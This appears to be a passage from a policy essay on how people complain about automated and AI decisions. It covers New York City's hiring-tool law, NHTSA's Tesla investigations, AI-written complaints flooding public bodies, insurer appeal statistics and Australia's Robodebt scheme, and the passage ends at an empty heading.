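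Complaints about a model itself follow a separate procedure. Article 89 lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. They must explain the facts and name the rules they think the provider has broken. The article gives affected people no such right. The Commission also opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025, mainly for people who work with model providers.

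### New York City's hiring law

New York City has had a law on AI hiring tools for longer than Europe has, and its experience is a warning about relying on complaints. *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

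The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 10% of men and 6% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. The employer must publish a summary of these ratios on its website, but the law sets no minimum, so a tool with a ratio of 0.6 can stay in use. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. The notice must say that candidates can request an alternative selection process, although the city's rules do not require the employer to provide one.

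Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). But the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or "substantially assist" it. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide for itself that it doesn't use its tool in any of these ways, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

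For *Null Compliance*, published in 2024, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues asked 155 students to look for the required information on employers' websites, as a job applicant might. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Someone looking at the website cannot tell these employers from one that is ignoring the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

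Publishing can even be riskier for an employer than posting nothing. A posted ratio of 0.6 gives rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination claim, while an employer that doesn't post risks a fine only if the department investigates.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective".

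The department had received two complaints in those two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The auditors tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general information line, and nine of their 12 calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that many went to other agencies, and that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools, so the department could not have found them later by searching.

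Misdirected calls cannot fully explain why so few complaints arrived. Even if only a quarter of real complaints got through, the two received would suggest about eight attempts in two years, in a city of more than eight million people. Most candidates probably never knew they had anything to complain about. They would learn of the tool from the employer's notice, and an employer that ignores the law doesn't send one.

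The department had also examined 32 companies that had published bias audits, and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations, including doubts about the bias auditors' independence, the data used and the way the results were posted. Nobody has tested these findings in a hearing. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies were among the few that had published anything, and compliance was probably worse among those that had not.

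The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying mainly on complaints. This reasoning is circular, because a department that learns of violations mostly through complaints, and receives two, will see little evidence of them whether or not employers obey the law.

The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, staff training, proper tracking of complaints, yearly checks that employers had renewed their audits, and more use of outside technical advice. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified.

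### What the city has changed since

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner after the election of Mayor Zohran Mamdani, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and reported that the department had more money and staff.

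DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains how to file a complaint and lists what people can report, such as an employer that used a tool without the required audit. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools affect employees.

These changes address the department's capacity and its handling of complaints. Extra investigators will do little about hiring tools if they wait for complaints, so it matters more whether Levine reverses the department's refusal to look for violations itself. He inherited that refusal, and his record at the Federal Trade Commission suggests he may reverse it.

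### Tesla drivers and the road-safety agency

American drivers have had far more success getting an authority to investigate AI. They can report a suspected fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) through one online form or by phone. The agency publishes the complaints, and its defects office watches them for trends.

In November 2021 the office noticed a rise in complaints about Teslas braking suddenly for no visible reason, usually on fast roads while the car was controlling its own speed. It had 99 complaints by the end of the year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened an investigation covering 695,000 cars. There was only about one complaint for every 2,200 of those cars, but the reports described the same fault in the same models.

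The investigation gave the agency access to Tesla's own records. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints made to the agency and 25,731 reports held by Tesla, about 22 times as many. Tesla's data also showed some behaviour consistent with its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, a pattern that a driver could not have known about.

Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA sent its first formal request for information in May, so that request cannot have caused the updates, although the wave of complaints, the press coverage and the investigation itself may have. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, more than four years after opening it, without requiring anything from Tesla. It had found no collisions and considered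 the danger low, but said that closing the case was not a finding that the cars had no defect.

It has opened other investigations into Tesla's driver-assistance software, including Full Self-Driving, which steers, accelerates and brakes but still requires an attentive driver.

| Investigation | What prompted it | Vehicles | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden braking | Driver complaints | 695,000 | Closed in June 2026 with no action required |
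| Moving the car by phone app | Reports of several crashes | Nearly 2.6 million | Closed in April 2026 after software updates |
| Full Self-Driving breaking traffic laws | Driver complaints, company crash reports and press reports | 2.88 million | Tesla had until 13 April 2026 to send some of its records |
| Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | Company crash reports | 2.41 million | Moved to a more advanced stage in March 2026; Tesla still answering questions in August |

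The agency linked the phone app feature to about 100 crashes but no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). None of these four cases has led to a recall so far. An earlier case, about Teslas that hit parked emergency vehicles while using driver assistance, led the company to recall about two million cars in December 2023 to update their software.

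### Why complaints were not enough even there

When NHTSA opened its case on traffic violations by Tesla's driver-assistance software in October 2025, 44 of its 58 reports came from drivers. They described cars running red lights, turning into oncoming traffic or going straight on from a turning lane. Only three of these complaints involved a crash, compared with 11 of the other 14 reports, which came from the press or from Tesla. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance software. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) combines the drivers' complaints, which supplied most of the near misses, with Tesla's reports, which supplied much of the evidence of serious harm. Several incidents had happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. Tesla has since taken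 action to fix the problem there.

Complaints had risen to 62 by December. This does not prove that the software was getting worse, because complaint numbers partly reflect how much attention a fault is getting. In the braking case, the agency noticed that complaints had increased around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla how far people drive each month with the software switched on, so that the agency can measure the risk as a rate instead of just counting complaints. It also asks for every related complaint, claim and lawsuit, and for a timeline of each crash starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. Tesla must hand over its internal tests, including drafts, and describe any relevant software change that might reach cars in the next 120 days.

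Getting the answers took time, and the software remained on the road while NHTSA waited. In January 2026, Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand for one of the questions, according to an extension memo (NHTSA, 2026). In March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to answer a further part, according to another memo (NHTSA, 2026).

The poor-visibility case began without any driver complaints, after Tesla reported crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of them fatal. A driver in such a crash may not know that poor visibility had impaired the cameras, and a pedestrian who dies cannot complain. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla did not report it until 27 June 2024, and began work on a software update the next day. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led the company to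 report too few crashes. Compulsory company reports therefore cover harm that complaints miss, but somebody has to check that the company is sending them.

NHTSA was still gathering evidence that summer. It sent Tesla new questions in July (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026) and extended the deadline for some of the answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

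### Why drivers got further than job applicants

Tesla drivers succeeded even though their legal position is weaker than that of a European with a data protection complaint. NHTSA does not have to investigate an individual complaint. Anyone can formally petition the agency to investigate, and it must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons if it refuses. But a federal appeals court held in 1988 that judges could not review such a refusal.

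The biggest difference is that a driver feels the car brake, while a New York candidate may not know that a tool exists. The car's make and model are also obvious, so the agency can group complaints about the same product. Even a candidate who received the notice might not learn which company made the tool. If employers had to name it, an authority could group complaints by product and find that ten complaints about different employers all involved the same vendor.

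NHTSA treats complaints as evidence about a product, whereas a data protection authority has to treat each one as a dispute to resolve. The American approach needs far fewer complaints to be useful, because one investigation can cover millions of cars and one software update can repair them all. But it offers little to the people who complain. None of the drivers who reported sudden braking received a decision on their own case, let alone compensation. A repair that ends the sudden braking may be enough for a driver, but fixing a hiring system is not enough for an applicant who has already lost the job.

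Market surveillance authorities could work in much the same way as NHTSA once the high-risk rules apply. They can draw on complaints made under Article 85, will receive compulsory reports of serious incidents, and can demand the provider's data. But they will lack NHTSA's steady flow of complaints from people who can see the fault for themselves. An authority that waited for 314 complaints about a hiring tool before opening a case might never open one, so it would need to act on much weaker signals, such as five complaints naming the same vendor, and test the tool itself.

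A right that people can enforce in court matters most when the regulator does not want to act. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, that prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use it. A person who files a discrimination charge under that Act can go to court if the state agency dismisses the charge or takes more than a year. Federal law provides a similar right, which mattered in September 2025, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact, as the Associated Press reported.

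## What happens when AI makes complaining cheap

New York City's regulator received two complaints about hiring tools in two years, but other authorities are getting more complaints than they can handle promptly. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recorded 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024. According to the commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), many complainants had used AI, which added to the volume and complexity of the documents they sent.

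### Why complaining costs less

Complaining takes effort at every stage, and AI tools reduce most of it. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) divides the effort into learning the rules, completing the required steps and coping with the stress of dealing with officials. If the applicant pastes her rejection email into a chatbot, it can explain that data protection law may entitle her to her score, draft the request to the insurance firm and turn the firm's evasive reply into a complaint to the authority. An AI agent with access to her email and calendar could also track the firm's deadline and write a reminder once it passed.

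A writer in Computer Weekly estimated that an AI agent could prepare and submit an appeal against a British council tax band with one click, for about 12p. At that price, an appeal is worth making even if it will probably fail. Someone with a one-in-fifty chance of recovering £500 gains £10 on average, which is too little to justify a weekend of paperwork but far more than 12p. Lower costs therefore attract people with weak cases as well as people with strong cases over small sums.

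Affected people who cannot afford a lawyer or who write poorly in the local language gain the most from AI help with complaints. A chatbot cannot tell a job applicant that a firm used an undisclosed AI hiring tool, but if she suspects it did, the chatbot can help her argue with the firm's lawyers.

AI has not saved comparable time for the people who receive complaints. In *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation* (Buck, 2026), the head of a British financial firm describes a complaint covering everything from investment performance to data protection. Some of its points deserved an investigation and others rested on assumptions the firm could check fairly quickly, but somebody had to read them all to find out which were which.

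### The 84 cases

Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public body, and the surge substantially strains that body. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, since most can now use tools such as web search.

They looked for examples in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as tax, health and regulatory complaints. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services and gathered evidence about them, and a human reviewer checked every case that entered the final dataset. Each case had to meet three conditions:

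- AI could plausibly make the service cheaper to use, for instance by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
- An official statement or another good source showed a matching change in demand.
- The public body itself, or a reputable outside source, attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 cases, in 11 jurisdictions, met all three criteria. Officials blamed AI in 58, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. The largest group, 19 cases, came from courts and legal services. Ten cases involved complaints to regulators, the category closest to a complaint about a hiring tool.

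Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 where they became both. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. An authority that limited each person to one complaint a year would receive fewer complaints but would still have to read one of that length. In 87% of the cases, people used AI to produce text with little effort, and in nearly all of those they handled the rest of the process themselves.

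Services are most exposed when a successful request is worth money or forces the public body to do a lot of work, and when the difficulty of applying, rather than any formal limit, has kept demand down. Courts and tax offices fit this description well, as do data protection authorities, because they must handle every valid complaint. A complaint under the AI Act about a hiring tool brings no money and obliges nobody to investigate, so fewer people may have a reason to send one.

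The study cannot prove that AI caused the surges. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for demand over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues included only services where somebody had reported a problem, so the dataset cannot show how common flooding is. The dataset probably also misses cases, because officials can recognise a chatbot's style in a long letter but not in the short boxes of an online form.

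Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would require many officials, in different countries and services, to have made the same mistake independently. This is a reasonable argument that AI has had some effect, but it is less convincing for any one surge, since an official with a backlog may find it convenient to blame AI.

### The complaint bodies' own figures

| Body | Earlier figure | Later figure | Increase |
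|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Data Protection Commission (new cases) | 11,091 in 2024 | 16,160 in 2025 | 1.5 times |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | 555 in 2024 | 2,725 in 2025 | 4.9 times |
| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 1,657,600 in 2023 | 6,635,400 in 2025 | 4 times |
| UK housing ombudsman | 2,600 in 2022 | Just over 7,000 in 2025 | 2.7 times |

The housing figures come from *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. It also gives a fivefold rise for the American bureau since ChatGPT's release.

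The American rise is the largest of the four in absolute terms but the hardest to attribute to AI. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows that complaints to the bureau, which handles disputes with lenders and credit agencies, had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021. In 2025, 88% of complaints concerned credit reports. The CFPB lists AI tools as one of several overlapping causes, along with credit repair companies that file complaints as part of their business and influencers who urge their followers to complain. The Frank on Fraud blog post *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* reports that 43% of the complaint texts the bureau had published came from templates, which people can copy without AI.

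Ireland's Data Protection Commission closed 11,734 cases in 2025, 12% more than the year before, but about 4,400 fewer than it received. It acknowledged that the surge had affected its response times. Its funding rose by less than 4%. In June 2026 its commissioners advised complainants to "submit something short and to the point", according to Brennan's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026).

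British officials object to the length of complaints as much as to their number. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *The Guardian*, cites an association of local government lawyers, which says that most complaints are now ten times as long as before and that the longest it knows of had about 200 pages. Not every count has risen sharply. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above its previous peak.

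### Whether the extra complaints are well founded

Many of the Irish Commission's extra cases appear to have been misdirected. The Commission treats a case as a formal complaint only after checking that it concerns the person's own data, that there may have been a breach and that the Commission is the right authority. In 2025, 3,385 cases passed these checks, about 720 more than in 2024, while total cases rose by about 5,070. About one in seven of the additional cases therefore became a formal complaint, compared with roughly one in four of all cases in 2024. But about 720 more people had a complaint that the Commission thought it should examine.

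Misdirected complaints are an even bigger problem for the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. According to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*, the supervisor links its surge in complaints to AI tools, and most of the complaints were inadmissible because they concerned bodies outside its remit. A chatbot that recommends the wrong authority wastes both the complainant's and the authority's time.

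The American evidence is more favourable to complainants. The three national credit agencies closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with relief other than money, such as correcting a credit report, up from 1.3 million in 2024. If those complaints were sound, rejecting the surge as spam would have left hundreds of thousands of errors uncorrected. But an agency may delete a disputed entry because that is cheaper than investigating it, so relief does not prove the complaint was right.

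Companies returned about 470,000 complaints in 2025 because they suspected the consumer of fraud. One credit agency made more than 90% of those returns. It may have received most of the fraudulent complaints, or it may have suspected fraud more readily than its competitors did.

None of these figures separates complaints written with AI from the rest, so they cannot show whether using a chatbot makes a complaint more or less likely to be justified. In the German social courts, Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that people's chances of winning had improved. The Irish Commission warns that AI tools often produce inaccurate or invalid requests, which can delay someone with a genuine grievance. An applicant whose chatbot cites a rule that doesn't exist may still be right that the hiring tool misread her Portuguese qualification.

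### Whom each response would shut out

Governments explicitly responded to the surge in just over half of the 84 cases, usually with small measures. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, limits or other obstacles in 14 and minor redesigns of the service in 13. Schmitz and colleagues expect such responses to stop most flooding. They are more worried that governments will choose obstacles because those are the quickest to introduce.

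| Response | What it handles best | Whom it could shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Large numbers of casual complaints | People with little money |
| Word limits and fixed forms | Very long complaints | People whose problem does not fit the form |
| Identity checks and limits per person | Mass filing by one person or company | People without accepted identification, or afraid to give their name |
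| More staff | Both volume and complexity | Nobody, though complainants wait while the body recruits |
| Automated sorting | Both volume and complexity | People whose sound complaint the software misjudges |
| Grouping similar complaints | Many reports of one fault | People with an unusual problem |

Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. A fee works badly where the most persistent filers are businesses. A credit repair company can pass a $20 fee on to a customer, while an unemployed applicant who stands to gain no money may give up. When objections to property valuations surged in the Netherlands, a reform targeted the business incentive directly by stopping intermediaries from collecting fees on certain types of request. Homeowners could still object, though some would have to do so without professional help.

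The CFPB's recent changes show how hard it is to filter out abuse without also discouraging legitimate complaints. Since February 2026, its complaint form has warned people not to complain about a credit report until they have disputed the error with the credit agency and waited 45 days, according to American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. NCLC, an organisation of consumer lawyers, objects in *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) that people must also agree to "onerous and legally dubious" statements about their eligibility. The bureau has since added a two-step login and questions about people who file for someone else, and it plans to check addresses, according to Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026).

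In National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, Joann Needleman, a lawyer who advises financial companies, says duplicates and standard texts are burying the real disputes. But Dean Kaplan, who runs a debt collection agency, predicts that login hurdles will deter legitimate complaints without reducing frivolous ones by much. His objection may become stronger as AI improves. Software can already pass many of the picture puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, so hurdles meant for software may end up stopping mainly people.

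Extra staff would avoid this unfairness, but workers at British public bodies are facing the additional load without extra money, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. Some bodies are therefore turning to AI themselves. Wiltshire Council is considering using it to summarise long emails and draft first replies. A summary that an official checks could save hours at little risk. Software that decides which complaints deserve attention is riskier, because one ranking tool could reject an applicant and another could then give her complaint low priority.

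mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) argues against restoring the old obstacles and for systems that turn individual requests into collective benefits. For hiring tools, an authority could answer 300 complaints about one vendor with a single test of its product. But it could not treat identical wording as a sign of fakery, because 300 real applicants may have asked the same chatbot for help. It would have to confirm that the complainants exist and count people rather than letters. It would also need to set aside the odd ones, such as the misread certificate, for someone to read individually.

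### Consequences for complainants and inspectors

Making it easier to complain helps those who want complaints to guide inspections, because people whom cost or language had kept silent can now complain. It doesn't help people who are afraid to complain or don't know that a tool assessed them. It also makes the number of complaints a less reliable signal. The 314 Tesla drivers who reported sudden braking each made some effort to do so, but one person with an AI agent could now produce 314 plausible reports in an afternoon. If younger applicants use chatbots more than older ones, the statistical test for unequal harm could also mislead, because it depends on how readily each group reports. Details that an authority can check, such as a job reference number and the date of a rejection, therefore become more useful than the number of complaints.

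Relying mainly on regulators carries the risk that complaints will take up time inspectors should spend on inspections. Market surveillance authorities need not investigate each complaint, so they could keep a fixed number of inspectors from handling complaints. But a flood of poor complaints would also give the authorities an excuse to ignore all of them.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments identify exposed services before a surge arrives, develop digital identity checks for them and clarify which limits the law allows. Authorities that will supervise hiring tools have until December 2027, when the high-risk rules start, to design their complaint forms. A short form could ask for the employer, the job and the date, with one box for what went wrong. The authority could then ask the employer which tool it used. An applicant could fill in the form without AI in about five minutes,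 and an official could read it in about a minute.

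## Whether people can use the rights they have

Many people whom a hiring tool wrongly marks down don't believe they have anything to complain about, so even a five-minute complaint form doesn't help them. Others give up when they have to find out whom to write to or wait months for an answer.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps from suffering a harm to seeking a remedy. Naming means recognising an experience as an injury. Blaming means holding somebody responsible for it and believing that something could be done. Claiming means asking that person or organisation for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if they reject it, and a long silence or a partial offer can count as a rejection.

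In one of their examples, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted for years that they would have trouble breathing after a decade on the job. They could not seek compensation until they saw their breathlessness as a disease and held their employer or the insulation's manufacturer responsible.

The applicant ranked 310th knows that the insurance firm rejected her, but she will see this as an ordinary disappointment unless she has reason to think the decision was wrong. If she learns that software misread her Portuguese qualification, she has to decide whether to blame the firm, the company that made the tool or the developer of the underlying model. She may instead blame herself for a badly laid-out CV. Her legal rights to an explanation and to contest the result become useful only after she has decided who is to blame.

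Felstiner and colleagues reported that most people with a problem give up early, often after telling friends but before contacting anyone responsible. They suspected that small claims courts and free legal advice could even increase inequality, because these help people who have already turned a bad experience into a dispute.

Some invented figures illustrate why the early steps matter so much. Suppose a faulty hiring tool wrongly denies 1,000 people an interview. If one in ten suspects a fault, three in ten of those blame somebody, and one in five of those make a claim, there will be six claims. Free legal help that doubled the final share to two in five would produce 12. A notice that led eight in ten to suspect a fault would produce 48, if they were as likely to go on to claim as people who became suspicious on their own. That is optimistic, but if they were only half as likely, the notice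 would still produce 24 claims, twice as many as free legal help.

People also drop out at the end of the process. By the time New York City's information line sent callers to the wrong agency, they would already have identified an injury and blamed an employer for it.

### A notice that nobody can demand

A law or policy can promise people a notice without letting them demand it. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) found an example when they studied North Carolina's rules for state agencies' use of AI. The title takes its Sanskrit terms from the economist Amartya Sen, who uses *niti* for rules and institutions and *nyaya* for what people actually get from them.

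The researchers interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, which advises on policy but cannot make law, five before the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four after. They also analysed 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina. They used language models to suggest how to classify the passages, but judged for themselves which provisions had legal force.

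North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework, issued in August 2025, requires an agency using AI to "provide notice to those who may be impacted by its use", but states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the state. If an agency uses AI to assess a family's benefits and doesn't tell them, it has broken its own rules, but the family cannot use the framework to make it comply.

The same framework requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems and monitor them. In September 2025 the governor ordered each cabinet agency to set up an oversight team, and provided for a public list of high-risk uses. All these duties were in effect by 8 September 2026, when the researchers closed their record. They found no AI-specific right to challenge or correct an agency's decision. The roadmap only recommended a public feedback channel by December 2026, disclosure to benefits applicants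 by March 2027, and staff in each agency to deal with problems by December 2027. Gaikwad and colleagues call this order "visibility-first governance", because officials could see the systems before the people affected could challenge them.

An inventory of systems is easier to set up than a right to sue or a complaints procedure, because the governor can order agencies to list their systems and an existing office can add the work to its routine. A right to sue needs a vote in the legislature, and a complaints procedure needs new staff and legal authority. One council member said of the difference, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates". Some members also said ordinary residents had been missing from the discussions, and one heard more from vendors than from constituents.

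A government can remove a duty set by executive policy as quickly as it imposed it. In 2024 the federal government told its agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. The memorandum that replaced those instructions in April 2025 kept the requirements for inventories, human oversight and appeals but dropped the notice and the opt-out.

A North Carolinian who loses benefits can still ask for a county hearing, then a state hearing, then court review, and she can look at her case file. But she has little reason to question the software's role in the decision if nobody has told her it had one.

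This evidence covers one state up to one date. The study has only one report for each of the other 18 states, so it cannot show whether their rules developed in the same order. It included no interviews with benefits claimants. Official documents cannot show how often agencies send the notices, and an agency may well notify everyone without being forced to.

Gaikwad and colleagues also suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that public inventories could win people's trust and so reduce the pressure for real remedies. If the disclosure planned for March 2027 reaches claimants and tells them how to appeal, that will count against the hypothesis.

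### Appeals against American health insurers

Patients in the United States start in a better position than the job applicant or the benefits claimant. When an insurer refuses to pay for treatment, the patient usually hears about it, knows which company refused and has a right to appeal, but few patients use that right.

*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans that people buy for themselves through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers refused about 85 million claims for treatment within their networks in 2024, and patients appealed at least 262,982 of those refusals, or about three in every thousand. When an insurer refused again, the patient could sometimes ask for an independent review, but patients did so in only 4% of these cases.

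The table also includes figures for prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people, and Medicaid plans serve people with low incomes. The 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers and come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

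| Plans and type of decision | Year | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov, payment after treatment | 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation | 2025 | Insurers need not publish this | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorisation | 2025 | Insurers need not publish this | 47% |
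| HealthCare.gov, prior authorisation | 2025 | Insurers need not publish this | 43% |

The two Medicare Advantage figures do not show that appeals became less successful. The 2024 figure, from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), covers the whole market and includes partial successes. The 2025 figure covers six insurers and leaves out urgent requests and prescription drugs.

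Some patients do not appeal because they do not know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured people believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, while 51% were unsure. Other patients had no need to appeal. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave for refusing claims in 2024 were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and an insurer may have paid after the doctor sent in a new claim.

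### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

Medicare Advantage patients choose which refusals to appeal, and they are more likely to appeal if their doctor thinks the case is strong or if they can't afford the treatment themselves. The refusals that nobody appealed may be very different, so the appeal results don't show that insurers were wrong about 80% of the time in 2024.

If every successful appeal corrected a mistake and every failed one confirmed a sound decision, then:

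share of refusals that were wrong = 0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × u ≈ 0.09 + 0.885u

Here *u* is the share of mistakes among the refusals that nobody appealed. If none were mistakes, insurers were wrong in about 9% of all refusals; if half were, about 54%; and if all were, about 98%. The appeals data are consistent with all three figures. Even 9% could be too high. KFF points out that insurers may have refused some requests only because the doctor left out a document, which the insurer then received with the appeal.

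To estimate *u*, somebody has to reread files that nobody appealed. The US health department's inspector general did something close to this with a random sample of 250 prior authorisation requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage companies had refused during one week in June 2019. It reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. More than 80% of appeals succeeded in 2019, so using that figure as the error rate would have overstated the rate roughly sixfold. At a 13% error rate, insurers would have wrongly refused more than 500,000 of the 4.1 million requests they turned down in 2024.

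If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case also goes automatically to an independent reviewer, so the patient doesn't have to know that the reviewer exists. Other complaint systems could copy this. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that automatic review may make insurers consider the first appeal more carefully. Medicaid and HealthCare.gov plans don't have it, and their insurers reverse fewer refusals, though differences between the patients and treatments could also explain that.

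None of these figures separates decisions that involved AI from the rest. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, patients' families allege that the company relied on an algorithm, nH Predict, to cut short payments for care after hospital stays, and that the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time. They base that number on how often appeals succeeded, so it has the same weakness as the 80% figure. UnitedHealth says that people make its coverage decisions and use the tool only for guidance. The KFF data neither confirm nor refute the 90% figure, though the lawsuit may yet produce better evidence.

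### Robodebt

A person who wins an appeal may not change anything for anyone else. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare department ran a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but automation let the department increase the number of checks from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

The benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the department took yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the software would calculate that she had concealed A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. The department asked people to prove otherwise, often with years-old payslips, and billed those who could not.

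In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average of this kind did not prove a debt. He decided five cases this way that year. The department accepted the results for those five people without appealing and continued averaging everyone else's income. An appeal would have gone to a higher tier of the tribunal, which published its decisions. The lower tier's rulings were private, so other people with the same kind of debt were unlikely to hear about them.

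Legal aid lawyers went to the Federal Court in 2019. The department cancelled the debt of their first client, Madeleine Masterton, which left the court with little to decide. In a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in November that her debt was unlawful. It had stopped relying on averages alone a few days earlier, 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

A class action followed, and in 2020 the government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds. The judge who approved that settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, described the scheme in 2023 as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The claimants used evidence from the inquiry to challenge the settlement, and in September 2025 the government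 agreed to pay another A$475 million.

| Body | What it could do | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunal | Cancel the debt in front of it | Power to stop the department using the same method on others |
| Ombudsman | Investigate and recommend changes | Power to order them |
| Federal Court, individual cases | Publicly declare a debt unlawful | A case to decide, if the department cancelled the debt first |
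| Federal Court, class action | Approve payments to hundreds of thousands of people | Full evidence of what officials had known, because the parties settled |
| Royal commission | Compel officials to testify and produce documents | Power to compensate victims or punish officials |

The people who won before the tribunal had named an injury, blamed the department and made a claim, but the scheme still carried on. A rule requiring public bodies to either appeal against such rulings or apply them to everyone in the same position might have ended Robodebt in 2017. The same rule would matter for a benefits algorithm, because without it a department can lose five cases and carry on as before if the other 433,000 people never bring one.

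### Disputes with online platforms

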